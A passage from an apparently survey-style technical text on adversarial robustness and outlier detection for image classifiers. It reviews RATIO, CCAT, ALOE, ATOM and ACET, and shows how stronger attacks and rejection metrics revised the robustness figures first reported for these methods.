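Two further results support the explanation. On house numbers, which are easy to tell apart from web photographs, RATIO-0.25 had an error of only 1.2%. Augustin and colleagues also measured the error on a mixture of half CIFAR-10 images and half outliers with random labels. The error of RATIO-0.25 fell from 20.0% to 6.6%, while that of adversarial training-0.5 rose from 1.1% to 24.2%. RATIO was thus fairly well calibrated for the mixture it had trained on.

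Augustin and colleagues applied temperature scaling to every network to compare their confidences fairly. For RATIO-0.25 on CIFAR-10, the best temperature was 0.43, which multiplies all logits by about 2.3. If one logit is 3 and the other nine are 0, this raises the confidence from 69% to 99%. The calibration error fell to 4.6% on CIFAR-10.1 and 2.7% on the CIFAR-10 test set.

The scaling does not change any labels and barely changes the AUC, but it also raises confidence on outliers. No single temperature can be right both for familiar images alone and for an even mixture with outliers. The best temperature depends on how often outliers occur in use, which $\lambda$ also represents.

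### Visual counterfactuals

The title of the RATIO paper promises better explanations of a classifier's decisions. A counterfactual explanation describes how an input would have to change for the decision to change, for example how an X-ray would have to look for the diagnosis to be a different disease. Augustin and colleagues make such explanations directly in pixel space. For an image $x$, a target class $t$ and a radius $\epsilon$, the visual counterfactual is

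$$x^{(t)} = \arg\max_{u \in B_2(x,\epsilon)} p_t(u).$$

This is the same computation as an attack that aims for a chosen class, and they approximate it with 500 steps of Auto-PGD. The chosen class can also be the one the network already predicts, and the result then shows what would raise the network's confidence.

With a plain network, the result doesn't help explain the classification. For example, the plain network classifies one image as a car with 63% confidence and as a ship with 36%. At a radius of 0.5, the search can already raise the confidence in either class to 100%, but the only visible change is fine noise. Such noise has little effect on a robust network, so the search has to add something the network has learned to associate with the class. With RATIO, cats acquire pointed ears, cars and trucks acquire wheels, and deer acquire antlers. The radii go up to 3 for CIFAR and house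 numbers and up to 21 for Restricted ImageNet.

The evidence that RATIO improves these explanations is images that the researchers judged by eye. They did not ask other people to rate the images, and they did not test whether the explanations help anyone predict what the network will do. To guard against picking only good examples, they also show counterfactuals for 48 images drawn at random from the 70 CIFAR-10 test images that all their networks misclassify.

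For familiar images, adversarial training produces results of much the same quality as RATIO. Augustin and colleagues found RATIO-0.25 and adversarial training-0.5 very similar on CIFAR-10 and saw no clear winner on Restricted ImageNet. RATIO did better on house numbers, where adversarial training-0.25 left many visual artefacts despite being about as robust.

The difference is clearer when the search starts from an outlier. Adversarially trained networks often become highly confident before any feature of the class is visible, while RATIO's confidence usually rises more gradually as the features appear. RATIO's average confidence around web photographs also rises more slowly with the radius, which gives this result some numerical support. The slower rise follows fairly directly from the outlier term, which trains the network to have low confidence around outliers.

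The paper also shows failures. Counterfactuals between cars and trucks often contain no change a person would recognise as meaningful. Some outliers reach 100% confidence without any interpretable feature. For the CIFAR-100 classes "girl", "woman", "boy" and "man", the search mostly distorts the image, possibly because the web photographs used as outliers include many people. On Restricted ImageNet, features often appear as a transparent layer over the original picture, or several dog heads appear in place of one dog.

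In one of these failures, when the target class was fish, the search produced a person, because many training photographs of fish show an angler holding the catch. The counterfactual revealed an association that the network should not rely on. Later researchers used similar objectives to generate whole images.

### RATIO on the RobustBench leaderboard

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, maintain a public leaderboard that tests robust classifiers with AutoAttack. They also accept results from attacks designed for a particular model if these lower its score. RATIO has three entries in the CIFAR-10 ranking for $\ell_2$ attacks of radius 0.5:

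| Network | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Rank in late 2020 (of 9) | Rank around 2022 (of 18) | Rank in early 2026 (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.08% | 72.91% | 4 | 13 | 16 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 92.23% | 76.25% | not listed | 7 | 10 |
| WideResNet-34-10, "extra" | 93.96% | 78.79% | not listed | 5 | 8 |

The ResNet-50 entry appears to be the RATIO-0.5 network from the paper. Its 72.91% is close to the 73.27% that Augustin and colleagues measured, so their result held up under the standard test. The two larger networks are not in the paper's main comparison. On this leaderboard, "extra" in a model's name usually means it was trained on additional data.

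The paper's claim to the best $\ell_2$ robustness on CIFAR-10 was soon out of date. By late 2020, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* listed networks from October of that year with robust accuracies of 74.50% and, using extra data, 80.53%. The top network on the early 2026 list has a robust accuracy of 84.97% and an accuracy of 95.54%. It is much larger, and its training used images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

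Network size explains part of RATIO's lower rank. The best WideResNet-34-10 without extra data in the 2020 list had a robust accuracy of 73.66% and an accuracy of 88.51%, both lower than those of the corresponding RATIO entry. But RATIO used more data, because it trains on web photographs as outliers. RobustBench also ranks methods only by robustness on familiar images and does not test confidence on outliers, the property that distinguishes RATIO from the methods now above it.

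## 2019 to 2023: training for low confidence on adversarial examples (CCAT)

RATIO trains a classifier to keep the correct label when an attacker alters a familiar image. A system that can reject inputs can instead give the altered image low confidence and refuse it. ACET lowered confidence on such images to some degree, although it wasn't designed to. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) made this the training goal in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training and Detection*. Their method, CCAT (Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training), needs no outliers because it pushes predictions toward a uniform distribution on attacked versions of the training images.

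### A label that fades with distance

For a training image $x$ of class $y$ and a perturbation $\delta$, CCAT trains on $x + \delta$ with a mixture of the true label $e_y$ and the uniform distribution:

$$\tilde{y}(\delta) = w(\delta)\, e_y + \big(1 - w(\delta)\big)\, \frac{\mathbf{1}}{K}, \qquad w(\delta) = \Big(1 - \min\big(1, \|\delta\|_\infty / \epsilon\big)\Big)^{\rho}.$$

An unaltered image has $w = 1$ and keeps its ordinary label. At the edge of the perturbation ball $w = 0$, and the target is uniform. The exponent $\rho$ sets how fast the label fades in between. With ten classes, the target probability of the correct class is:

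| Size of the perturbation | $\rho = 1$ | $\rho = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 $\epsilon$ | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 $\epsilon$ | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| 0.25 $\epsilon$ | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 $\epsilon$ | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| $\epsilon$ | 0.10 | 0.10 |

CCAT normally uses $\rho = 10$, which makes the target practically uniform from half the radius outward. If $\epsilon$ is 8/255, changing pixels by just 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image, already lowers the target to 0.34.

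Half of each training batch consists of unaltered images. For the other half, PGD searches an $\ell_\infty$ ball around each image for the perturbation $\delta$ that maximizes the probability of the most likely wrong class, $\max_{k \ne y} p_k(x + \delta)$. The size of this perturbation determines the target, and the loss is the cross-entropy between target and prediction. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) retrained CCAT with the original settings. Their PGD took 40 steps and started from either the image itself or a random point near it.

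Stutz and colleagues analyse a toy problem that shows why CCAT may reduce accuracy on unaltered images less than adversarial training does. All the data lie at two points exactly $\epsilon$ apart, with 70% at the first point in class A and 30% at the second in class B. An attacker can move an image from either point to the other. At the second point, adversarial training therefore uses unaltered images labelled B with weight 0.3 and attacked images labelled A with weight 0.7. The best prediction there is A, which is wrong for the 30% of unaltered data in class B. CCAT gives the attacked images a uniform label, so their weight splits into 0.35 for each class. Class B then has a total weight of 0.65, so the network predicts B with 65% confidence and makes no errors on unaltered data.

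### Beyond the training radius

CCAT never trains on perturbations larger than $\epsilon$ or on attacks in other norms, but Stutz and colleagues expected it to resist both. Adversarial training trains the network to predict confidently up to the edge of the $\epsilon$-ball but does not constrain its predictions outside, where it may well remain confident until it crosses into another class. A CCAT network already predicts a uniform distribution well inside the ball. They hoped it would continue to do so farther out, since a uniform prediction favors no class that the network could extrapolate.

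Attacks in other norms require the same kind of extrapolation. An attack that changes one pixel value from 0 to 1 exceeds a training radius of 0.03 by a factor of 33, so the attacked image lies far outside the training ball even though most of it is unchanged. Low confidence there would have to carry over from smaller changes in the same direction.

This is an assumption about how networks generalise, and the loss does not enforce it. It cannot hold at every distance, because the theorem about scaled inputs also applies to ReLU networks trained with CCAT. Experiments are needed to determine whether confidence stays low as far as an attacker can go within the valid pixel range.

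### Robust error with a reject option

Ordinary robust error counts every wrong label as a failure. For a classifier that rejects inputs with confidence below a threshold $\tau$, a wrong label does no harm if the confidence is too low for acceptance. Stutz and colleagues therefore count an error only when the attacked image is both misclassified and accepted:

$$\mathrm{RErr}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_n \max_{u \in B(x_n, \epsilon),\, \mathrm{Conf}(u) \ge \tau} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_k p_k(u) \ne y_n\big]}{\sum_n \max_{u \in B(x_n, \epsilon)} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{Conf}(u) \ge \tau\big]}.$$

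The denominator leaves out images for which the classifier rejects every point in the ball. If the attacker finds an accepted, misclassified version of 40 images out of 100, and the classifier rejects every version of another 10, the robust error is 40/90, or 44%.

They set the threshold $\tau$ using only unaltered held-out images, so that the classifier accepts 99% of those it classifies correctly.

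The experiments used MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. CCAT trained only on $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, with a radius of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.03 for the two colour datasets. The evaluation combined seven attacks, some with full access to the network and some that saw only its outputs, with up to 50 restarts and 5,000 steps. For each image, the worst result counted. Stutz and colleagues compared CCAT with adversarial training on the same even mix of unaltered and attacked images, and gave both a reject option. On SVHN, the robust errors were:

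| Attack | Adversarial training | CCAT |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, radius 0.03 (seen in training) | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| $\ell_\infty$, radius 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% |
| $\ell_2$ | 99.4% | 29.0% |
| $\ell_1$ (sum of all changes) | 99.5% | 31.7% |
| $\ell_0$ (number of changed pixels) | 73.6% | 3.5% |

The $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ results are the best evidence for the extrapolation argument, because adversarial training gave almost no protection against those attacks. On the other datasets, CCAT had higher robust error than adversarial training against the attack seen in training (7.4% versus 1.7% on MNIST and 68.4% versus 62.7% on CIFAR-10). Doubling the $\ell_\infty$ radius to 0.06 on CIFAR-10 raised CCAT's error to about 92%, so its low confidence did not extend even that far.

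Without the reject option, CCAT's robust error was 91% on SVHN and 95% on CIFAR-10. Nearly all of its protection comes from rejecting low-confidence inputs, so its robustness depends on whether an attacker can find inputs that it misclassifies with high confidence.

*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) identifies a weakness in CCAT. The training target specifies the probability of the true class, but at test time the system doesn't know the true class, so it thresholds the largest probability instead. If the predicted label is wrong, the largest probability belongs to another class and may not have decayed as intended. The target also specifies low probabilities for all the wrong classes, so the weakness matters at points where training has failed to reach the target, and attackers look for those points.

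Pang and colleagues compared rejecting images by confidence with rejecting them by the probability of the true class, using an ordinary adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack was 53.6%. Rejecting by confidence raised the accuracy on accepted images to 57.2%, while rejecting by the probability of the true class would have raised it to 88.8%. A deployed system can't compute this probability because it doesn't know the true class, so they trained an extra output to estimate this probability and noted that CCAT could use the same addition.

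### Attacks that aim for acceptance

An attack designed for ordinary classifiers can make a classifier with a reject option look safer than it is. Such attacks often maximize the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, which depends only on the probability of the correct class. Suppose the attack can reach two points. At the first, the correct class has probability 0.01 and the other nine have 0.11 each. At the second, the correct class has 0.05 and one wrong class has 0.87. The cross-entropy is 4.6 at the first point and 3.0 at the second, so the attack chooses the first. The classifier rejects that point, and the evaluation counts this as a success for the defence, even though the attack could have found a confident error at the second.

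Chen and colleagues measured this effect on their own defence, described below, which also rejects inputs. On SVHN, its robust accuracy was 64.2% under AutoAttack and 56.7% under an attack designed to produce confident errors that the defence accepts. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 60.7% and 57.4%.

The attacks in the CCAT paper already maximised the confidence in a wrong class, so they did not have this flaw. Chen and colleagues still found a stronger attack. It runs a separate search for each wrong class $j$, raising $\log p_j$, and keeps the most confident result. It also tries three step sizes, with 200 steps and five random restarts for each. With nine wrong classes, each image takes 135 searches and 27,000 steps in total. Chen and colleagues compared it with the main PGD attack from the CCAT paper, which ran for 1,000 steps with ten restarts and cuts its step size when a step brings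 no improvement.

The comparison used a stricter score than the CCAT paper. It counts an image as robust only if the classifier accepts and correctly labels the unaltered version, and either rejects or correctly labels every perturbed version the attack finds. The larger radius, which CCAT had not seen in training, was 0.4 for MNIST and 16/255 for the others. CCAT's robust accuracy by this score was:

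| Trained on | Training radius, older attack | Training radius, new attack | Larger radius, older attack | Larger radius, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 88.5% | 83.2% | 85.3% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | 64.1% | 45.3% | 62.3% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.7% | 27.7% | 38.2% | 8.8% |

Doubling the radius hardly seemed to affect CCAT on SVHN and CIFAR-10 under the older attack, but the new attack leaves little robustness at the larger radius on either dataset. Chen and colleagues did not test separately how much of the difference came from targeting each class, varying the step size or using more computation. One likely reason the older attack did worse is that a CCAT network's output is nearly flat around familiar images. Which wrong class is slightly ahead there is a poor guide to where a confident error lies, so a search that targets whichever wrong class is currently ahead can easily stall.

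The table makes the published CIFAR-10 results look further off than they were, because it includes only one of the seven original attacks. All seven together had already produced a robust error of 68.4% at the training radius and about 92% at the larger one, close to the error under the new attack. The SVHN result changed much more, from a published error of 53.1% at the larger radius to the 90.9% implied by the new attack. The stricter score explains only a small part of this increase, since CCAT rejected or misclassified about 9% of unaltered SVHN images.

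Chen and colleagues also compared CCAT with an adversarially trained network that they gave a confidence threshold. Each threshold rejected about 1% of correctly classified validation images on MNIST and 5% on the other datasets. The attacks included AutoAttack as well as the new one, which lowered CCAT's SVHN figure at the larger radius from 9.1% to 5.5%.

| Trained on | Radius | Adversarial training, no rejection | Adversarial training with threshold | CCAT |
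|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 84.7% | 91.6% | 83.2% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 45.1% | 46.1% | 45.3% |
| SVHN | 16/255 | 11.7% | 11.8% | 5.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 47.6% | 50.0% | 27.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 10.8% | 10.5% | 8.8% |

On MNIST, CCAT's low confidence extends beyond the training radius, where adversarial training fails completely. On the colour datasets, CCAT has no advantage at either radius, and on CIFAR-10 it performs much worse at the radius it trained on. These figures come from one training run per method and 1,000 test images, so differences of one or two percentage points mean little. All the attacks were $\ell_\infty$, so CCAT's large gains against $\ell_2$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ attacks have had no comparable retest.

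CCAT kept its advantage on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, it rejected 9.1% of them and classified 93.2% of the rest correctly, compared with 13.0% and 90.6% for adversarial training with a threshold.

### The cost of rejecting small changes

All these scores treat the rejection of an attacked image as harmless. Chen and colleagues object that rejection can be costly. If a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, it may need a person to step in, and an attacker could cause this on purpose. Their alternative score counts rejection as an error when the change is small. Let $F(u)$ be the system's output, either a class or the rejection symbol $\bot$, and let $\alpha$ be between 0 and 1. An image counts as an error if either of these holds:

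$$F(u) \ne y \;\text{ for some } u \in B(x, \alpha\epsilon), \qquad \text{or} \qquad F(u) \notin \{y, \bot\} \;\text{ for some } u \in B(x, \epsilon).$$

At $\alpha = 0$, rejecting an image counts as an error only if the image is unaltered, as in the tables above. At $\alpha = 1$, rejecting any image in the ball counts as an error, which gives the ordinary robust error.

CCAT does very badly on this measure. On CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon = 8/255$, its error is 72.3% at $\alpha = 0$ and 100.0% at $\alpha = 0.05$. At the latter setting, the attacker could make the system fail on every test image, either by causing an accepted error or by forcing a rejection with a change of less than half a brightness step. The error of adversarial training with a threshold rises only from 50.0% to 50.1%. The MNIST network that did well at radius 0.4 also does badly here, with an error of 99.4% at $\alpha = 0.05$,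 where the change used to force a rejection can be at most 0.02.

CCAT's training target directly causes this behaviour. At a twentieth of the training radius, the target confidence is only 64%, and a threshold chosen to accept nearly all unaltered images can easily be higher than that. A smaller $\rho$ would make the target confidence fall more slowly with distance, but an attacker could exploit the higher confidence that remains.

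Chen and colleagues propose a defence that does not use confidence. It takes an adversarially trained network, runs ten PGD steps within a radius of 0.0055 of each input, and rejects the input if the label changes. On CIFAR-10, this raised the network's robust accuracy to 56.7% at radius 8/255 and 17.1% at 16/255, again with no penalty for rejecting attacked images. At $\alpha = 0.05$ its error at 8/255 stays at 43.3%, so it seldom rejects tiny changes that the other defences would classify correctly. In use, the defence needs ten extra forward and backward passes for every input.

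### How much a reject option can help

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a limit on how much easier it is to reject an attacked image than to classify it. Any system that is robust with rejection at radius $\epsilon$ can be turned into a classifier without rejection that is at least as robust at radius $\epsilon/2$.

Given an input $u$, the new classifier returns the original system's label if the system accepts $u$. If not, it searches for any accepted point within $\epsilon/2$ of $u$ and returns that point's label. Suppose $u$ is an attacked version of $x$, at most $\epsilon/2$ away, and the original system is robust on $x$. If the system rejects $u$, the search must succeed, because $x$ itself is accepted and close enough. Any point it finds is within $\epsilon$ of $x$ by the triangle inequality, and the system correctly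 labels every point it accepts within that distance, so the new classifier returns the correct label.

Searching a whole ball exactly is infeasible for a deep network, so this is not a practical defence. But it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that data currently limits robust classification more than computation does, so the theorem offers a way to check whether a claimed result is plausible. A claim of 90% robust accuracy with rejection at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 implies a computationally inefficient classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, when the best known result without extra data was about 79%. Of the 14 published detection defences that Tramèr examined, 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any then known.

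The check would have raised doubts about the retrained CCAT networks' results on SVHN. The older attack left 62.3% robust accuracy at 16/255, which implies a classifier with 62.3% robust accuracy at 8/255. In the same experiments, adversarial training reached 45.1% at 8/255, and its variant TRADES reached 52.0%. On CIFAR-10, the older attack left 38.2%, which is below the 47.6% of adversarial training and would have passed the check, yet the new attack lowered it to 8.8%.

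## From 2019: stronger attacks on ACET and its successors

A stronger attack removed most of CCAT's apparent robustness on colour images. Stronger attacks had a similar effect on methods that train on outliers. Papers on ACET's successors reported high AUCs under attack, but later attacks on some of the same networks reduced those AUCs to close to zero. ACET's own scores on nearly the same test range from 4.0% to 80.5%, depending on who trained the network and how.

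### An early sign of gradient masking

In 2019, Sehwag and colleagues attacked two detectors built on CIFAR-10 classifiers. One was ODIN, which divides the logits of an ordinary network by a large temperature and slightly shifts each input before computing the confidence. The other was the classifier that Lee, Lee and colleagues had trained to give uniform predictions on outliers from a generator. Each detector's threshold accepted 95% of in-distribution images. The attack took 100 PGD steps toward a randomly chosen class. The table gives the share of attacked outliers that each detector accepted.

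| Source of outliers | ODIN, radius 8/255 | ODIN, radius 16/255 | Uniform penalty, radius 8/255 | Uniform penalty, radius 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 97.4% | 46.4% | 47.5% |
| VOC12 photographs | 74.4% | 97.4% | 47.1% | 47.2% |
| Internet photographs | 81.6% | 98.7% | 42.5% | 45.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 72.6% | 99.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.0% | 4.2% | 20.9% | 21.9% |

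The much greater apparent robustness of the classifier with the uniform penalty is suspicious, because doubling the radius barely helped the attacker. Even when Sehwag and colleagues removed the limit on the size of the change, the acceptance rate did not approach 100%. An attacker without a limit could replace the outlier with a real CIFAR-10 photograph, which the detector accepts 95% of the time, so the attack failed to find high-confidence inputs that existed. Sehwag and colleagues suspected that the network's gradients gave the attack no useful direction. If so, the true acceptance rates within these balls may be far higher than 47.5%.

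They also tried a defence that adds an outlier class and trains adversarially on both familiar images and outliers. With only 5,000 ImageNet photographs as training outliers, the success rate of attacks that altered other ImageNet photographs to make the classifier predict a chosen class fell from 44.9% to 7.4%.

### ALOE: attacks on both sides

In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) considered an attacker who can both lower a detector's confidence on familiar images and raise it on outliers. Their method, ALOE (Adversarial Learning with inliner and Outlier Exposure), has the same objective as RATIO, but with $\ell_\infty$ balls of equal size around familiar images and outliers. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 and the default radius was 1/255, the smallest change possible in an 8-bit image. At that radius, the training search took two PGD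 steps per image, compared with 40 in ACET.

The evaluation attacked in-distribution images and outliers at the same time, with ten steps of size 1/255. The CIFAR-10 results below are AUCs in percent, averaged over six sets of outliers.

| Training method | No attack | Radius 1/255 | Radius 2/255 | Radius 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 98.5 | 25.1 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Adversarial training | 87.2 | 66.7 | 56.0 | 48.0 |
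| Adversarial training with unaltered outliers | 97.8 | 78.4 | 66.9 | 59.2 |
| ALOE | 98.3 | 91.3 | 83.3 | 75.5 |

Perturbing the outliers as well as the familiar images clearly helps against this attack. It lowers accuracy slightly on CIFAR-10 (93.9%, against 94.1% for plain training) and more on CIFAR-100 (71.6%, against 75.3%), where ALOE's AUC at radius 1/255 was only 61.2%. Despite its high AUC, the CIFAR-10 network accepted 54.0% of the outliers at radius 1/255 when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images.

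Adding ODIN to ALOE raised the CIFAR-10 score at this radius from 91.3% to 92.7%. The attack did not account for ODIN's temperature scaling or input shift, so some of this gain may come from the attack not being adapted to the detector.

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why robustness might carry over to new outliers. Let $R_{\text{train}}(G)$ be the error rate of a detector $G$ under attack, averaged equally over familiar images and training outliers, and let $R_{\text{test}}(G)$ be the same quantity with the test outliers. Then

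$$R_{\text{test}}(G) \;\le\; \inf_{G^*} R_{\text{test}}(G^*) + R_{\text{train}}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d.$$

The first term is the lowest error any detector of the same type can reach. The quantity $d$ measures how differently detectors rank on the training and test outliers, and it is small if a detector that does better on one also does better on the other. The bound uses the true worst-case error on the training outliers, but an attack can only give a lower limit on this error. If the search used in training misses the worst points, $R_{\text{train}}$ can be large even though the training loss is small.

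### ATOM: training on hard outliers

A network soon learns to recognise most images in a large web collection as outliers, and these then contribute little to training. *ATOM* (Adversarial Training with informative Outlier Mining) therefore looks for outliers that the current network finds hard. The classifier has an extra class, $K+1$, for outliers. The method regularly scores a large random sample of outliers by the probability of this class and trains on images for which it is low. With this selection as the out-distribution, the objective is

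$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \text{in}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{hard}}\Big[\max_{u \in B_\infty(z,\epsilon)} -\log p_{K+1}(u)\Big].$$

Like ACET, ATOM leaves familiar images unaltered. Its detector uses the probability of the extra class instead of the confidence, so an attacker has to lower that probability.

The reported AUC for CIFAR-10 was 99.2% on unaltered outliers and 88.9% under an $\ell_\infty$ attack. For CIFAR-100, the figures were 93.1% and 88.0%. In an ablation, mining without adversarial training did about as well as the two combined on unaltered outliers and on outliers with ordinary corruptions such as blur, but good results under attack required both.

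### Why flat networks are hard to attack

All these methods reward a network whose output hardly changes around outliers. The attacks meant to test them follow gradients, which are close to zero in such flat regions. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that this is a bigger problem here than in ordinary tests of robust accuracy. A network that classifies well is unlikely to be completely flat throughout the ball around an in-distribution image. Around an outlier, all the ReLU units in one layer can easily be off, and then every gradient is exactly zero.

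A variant of the earlier example with 3,072 pixel values shows the effect. Suppose the first of ten logits is $\max(0, t)$, where $t$ is a weighted sum of the pixel values with weights of 0.01 and −0.01, and the other nine logits are 0. For one outlier, $t = -2$, so the unit is off, the prediction is uniform and the gradient is zero. PGD starting from this image never moves. But an attacker who shifted every pixel value by 0.3 in the direction that increases $t$ would add 9.2 to $t$, raising the logit to 7.2 and the confidence to 99.3%.

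Random restarts would not reveal this. As in the earlier example, random shifts typically change $t$ by only about 0.17, but the unit needs a change of 2 to switch on. Every restart would therefore begin in the same flat region, and the measured confidence would be 10%, the best possible result for the defender.

The quantity that the attack optimises can cause trouble too. ALOE's evaluation attacked outliers by lowering the entropy of the prediction, $H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$. Its derivative with respect to logit $k$ is

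$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial f_k} = -p_k\,(\log p_k + H),$$

which is zero for every class when the prediction is uniform. For log-confidence, the derivative with respect to the top logit is still 0.9 at a uniform prediction over ten classes. An $\ell_\infty$ attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient does no harm until rounding turns it into zero. At predictions that are uniform to within rounding error, however, an attack on the entropy stalls, while one on the log-confidence can still move if the logits respond to the pixels at all.

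### Attacks designed for flat networks

The main remedy is to start from many different points. On MNIST, Bitterwolf and colleagues raised the contrast of each image as far as possible within the ball. With a radius of 0.3, this sets pixel values above 0.7 to 1 and lowers all others by 0.3, but not below 0. They found that these starting points more often have usable gradients. They also began some searches within 0.01 of the original image, because a random change of up to 0.3 often landed in a flat region.

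They also adapted the step size, because a fixed step could jump from a sloping region into a flat one and get stuck there. Their second attack began with a step of 0.1 and multiplied it by 1.1 whenever the confidence rose. Otherwise, it returned to the previous point and halved the step. They also reused the best attacked images from all the other networks as starting points, the technique that had exposed CEDA's weakness. For each outlier, they kept the highest confidence that any attack had reached.

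Meinke and colleagues used a similar suite in 2022. It included Auto-PGD with 500 steps and five random restarts, and a 200-step search with adaptive step sizes. The 200-step search started from seven points: a lower-contrast version of the image, three random points in the ball and three almost unchanged copies of the image. They also ran SquareAttack, which uses no gradients. It tries random changes to square patches and keeps those that raise the score, with up to 5,000 queries per image. Every attack optimised the same score that the detector uses.

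The attack suite was close to optimal on Meinke and colleagues' own classifier, which has proved limits on its confidence. In their main tests, no attack could have lowered its adversarial AUC by more than a further 1.4 percentage points. ACET and ATOM have no proved limits on their confidence, so the suite cannot be checked this way on them.

### ACET and ATOM retrained

Meinke and colleagues found ACET and ATOM much less robust than *ATOM* had reported. To compare them fairly with other methods, they retrained both with ATOM's original code and a ResNet-18 architecture, using an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.01 for both training and the attack. The near outliers in the table are CIFAR-100 images for the CIFAR-10 classifiers and CIFAR-10 images for the CIFAR-100 classifiers. All figures are percentages.

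| Trained on | Method | Accuracy | AUC, near outliers | Adversarial AUC, near outliers | Adversarial AUC, house numbers | Adversarial AUC, classrooms | Adversarial AUC, blurred noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain | 95.0 | 90.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier Exposure | 94.9 | 91.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ACET | 93.4 | 86.0 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 40.2 |
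| CIFAR-10 | ATOM | 93.6 | 78.3 | 21.7 | 24.1 | 20.1 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain | 77.4 | 77.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier Exposure | 77.3 | 77.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | ACET | 73.0 | 73.0 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 12.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | ATOM | 68.3 | 78.3 | 50.3 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 80.7 |

On attacked photographs, the retrained ACET networks are hardly better than Outlier Exposure, which has no defence against attacks. ATOM does somewhat better on CIFAR-10 and much better on CIFAR-100, but its CIFAR-100 network is 9.1 percentage points less accurate than the plain one. Meinke and colleagues think a more sophisticated attack could well lower these scores further.

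Even the better scores would be of little use at the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of familiar images. At that threshold, the CIFAR-100 network trained with ATOM also accepts 94.7% of attacked classroom photographs and 99.6% of attacked CIFAR-10 images. When the attack radius was raised to 8/255, about three times the training radius, this network's adversarial AUCs fell to between 10.4% and 23.5%.

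On CIFAR-10, ACET and ATOM failed even on held-out images from the training out-distribution, where their adversarial AUCs were 5.6% and 22.3%. Poor generalisation from training outliers to new ones was therefore not the main problem. The error on the training outliers, a term in the bound from Chen and colleagues, was already large. PGD had evidently missed the worst points during training, so the networks never learned to lower their confidence there.

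Yet the same ACET and ATOM networks looked robust on some other test sets. On iSUN, a collection of scene photographs, their adversarial AUCs were 92.1% and 98.8% respectively, and on uniform noise both were close to 100%. The noise results are the least reliable, because the attack seems to have been weak there. Meinke and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 classifier had an adversarial AUC of 94.7% on uniform noise but a guaranteed AUC of only 35.0%, a far wider gap than on most sets of photographs.

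### The networks released with ATOM

In an appendix to the same paper, Meinke and colleagues attacked networks that ATOM's developers had trained, including their versions of ACET. These networks used DenseNet, another convolutional architecture, and a training radius of 8/255. The attacks used a radius of 0.01, less than a third of that, so the test should have been easy. The table gives the adversarial AUCs in percent.

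| Trained on | Method | Accuracy | Near outliers | House numbers | Classrooms | Blurred noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ACET | 91.5 | 80.5 | 87.6 | 95.0 | 98.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ATOM | 95.2 | 14.4 | 8.6 | 40.0 | 18.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | ACET | 74.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | ATOM | 75.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 9.3 | 15.0 |

Both ATOM networks fail, although the original paper reported average AUCs of about 88% under attack in a ball three times as wide. The test outliers are not identical, but that cannot plausibly explain such a large difference. The original attack must have missed most of the points where the networks were confident.

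The released CIFAR-10 network trained with ACET is an exception to this pattern. Its adversarial AUC on CIFAR-100 images is 80.5%, about twenty times that of the retrained network under the same attack. The paper's main text argues that retraining did not cause the poor CIFAR-10 results, since the released networks did even worse. This claim about the released networks is broadly right for ATOM, except on classroom photographs, but wrong for ACET.

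### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

The released networks and the retrained ones were also trained with different outliers. Most work since Outlier Exposure had used 80 Million Tiny Images, but the dataset's creators withdrew it in 2020 because some of its class labels were offensive. The detection methods never used the labels, but Meinke and colleagues supported the decision and used shrunken photographs from OpenImages as the outliers for their main networks. They kept results with 80 Million Tiny Images in an appendix for comparison with earlier work.

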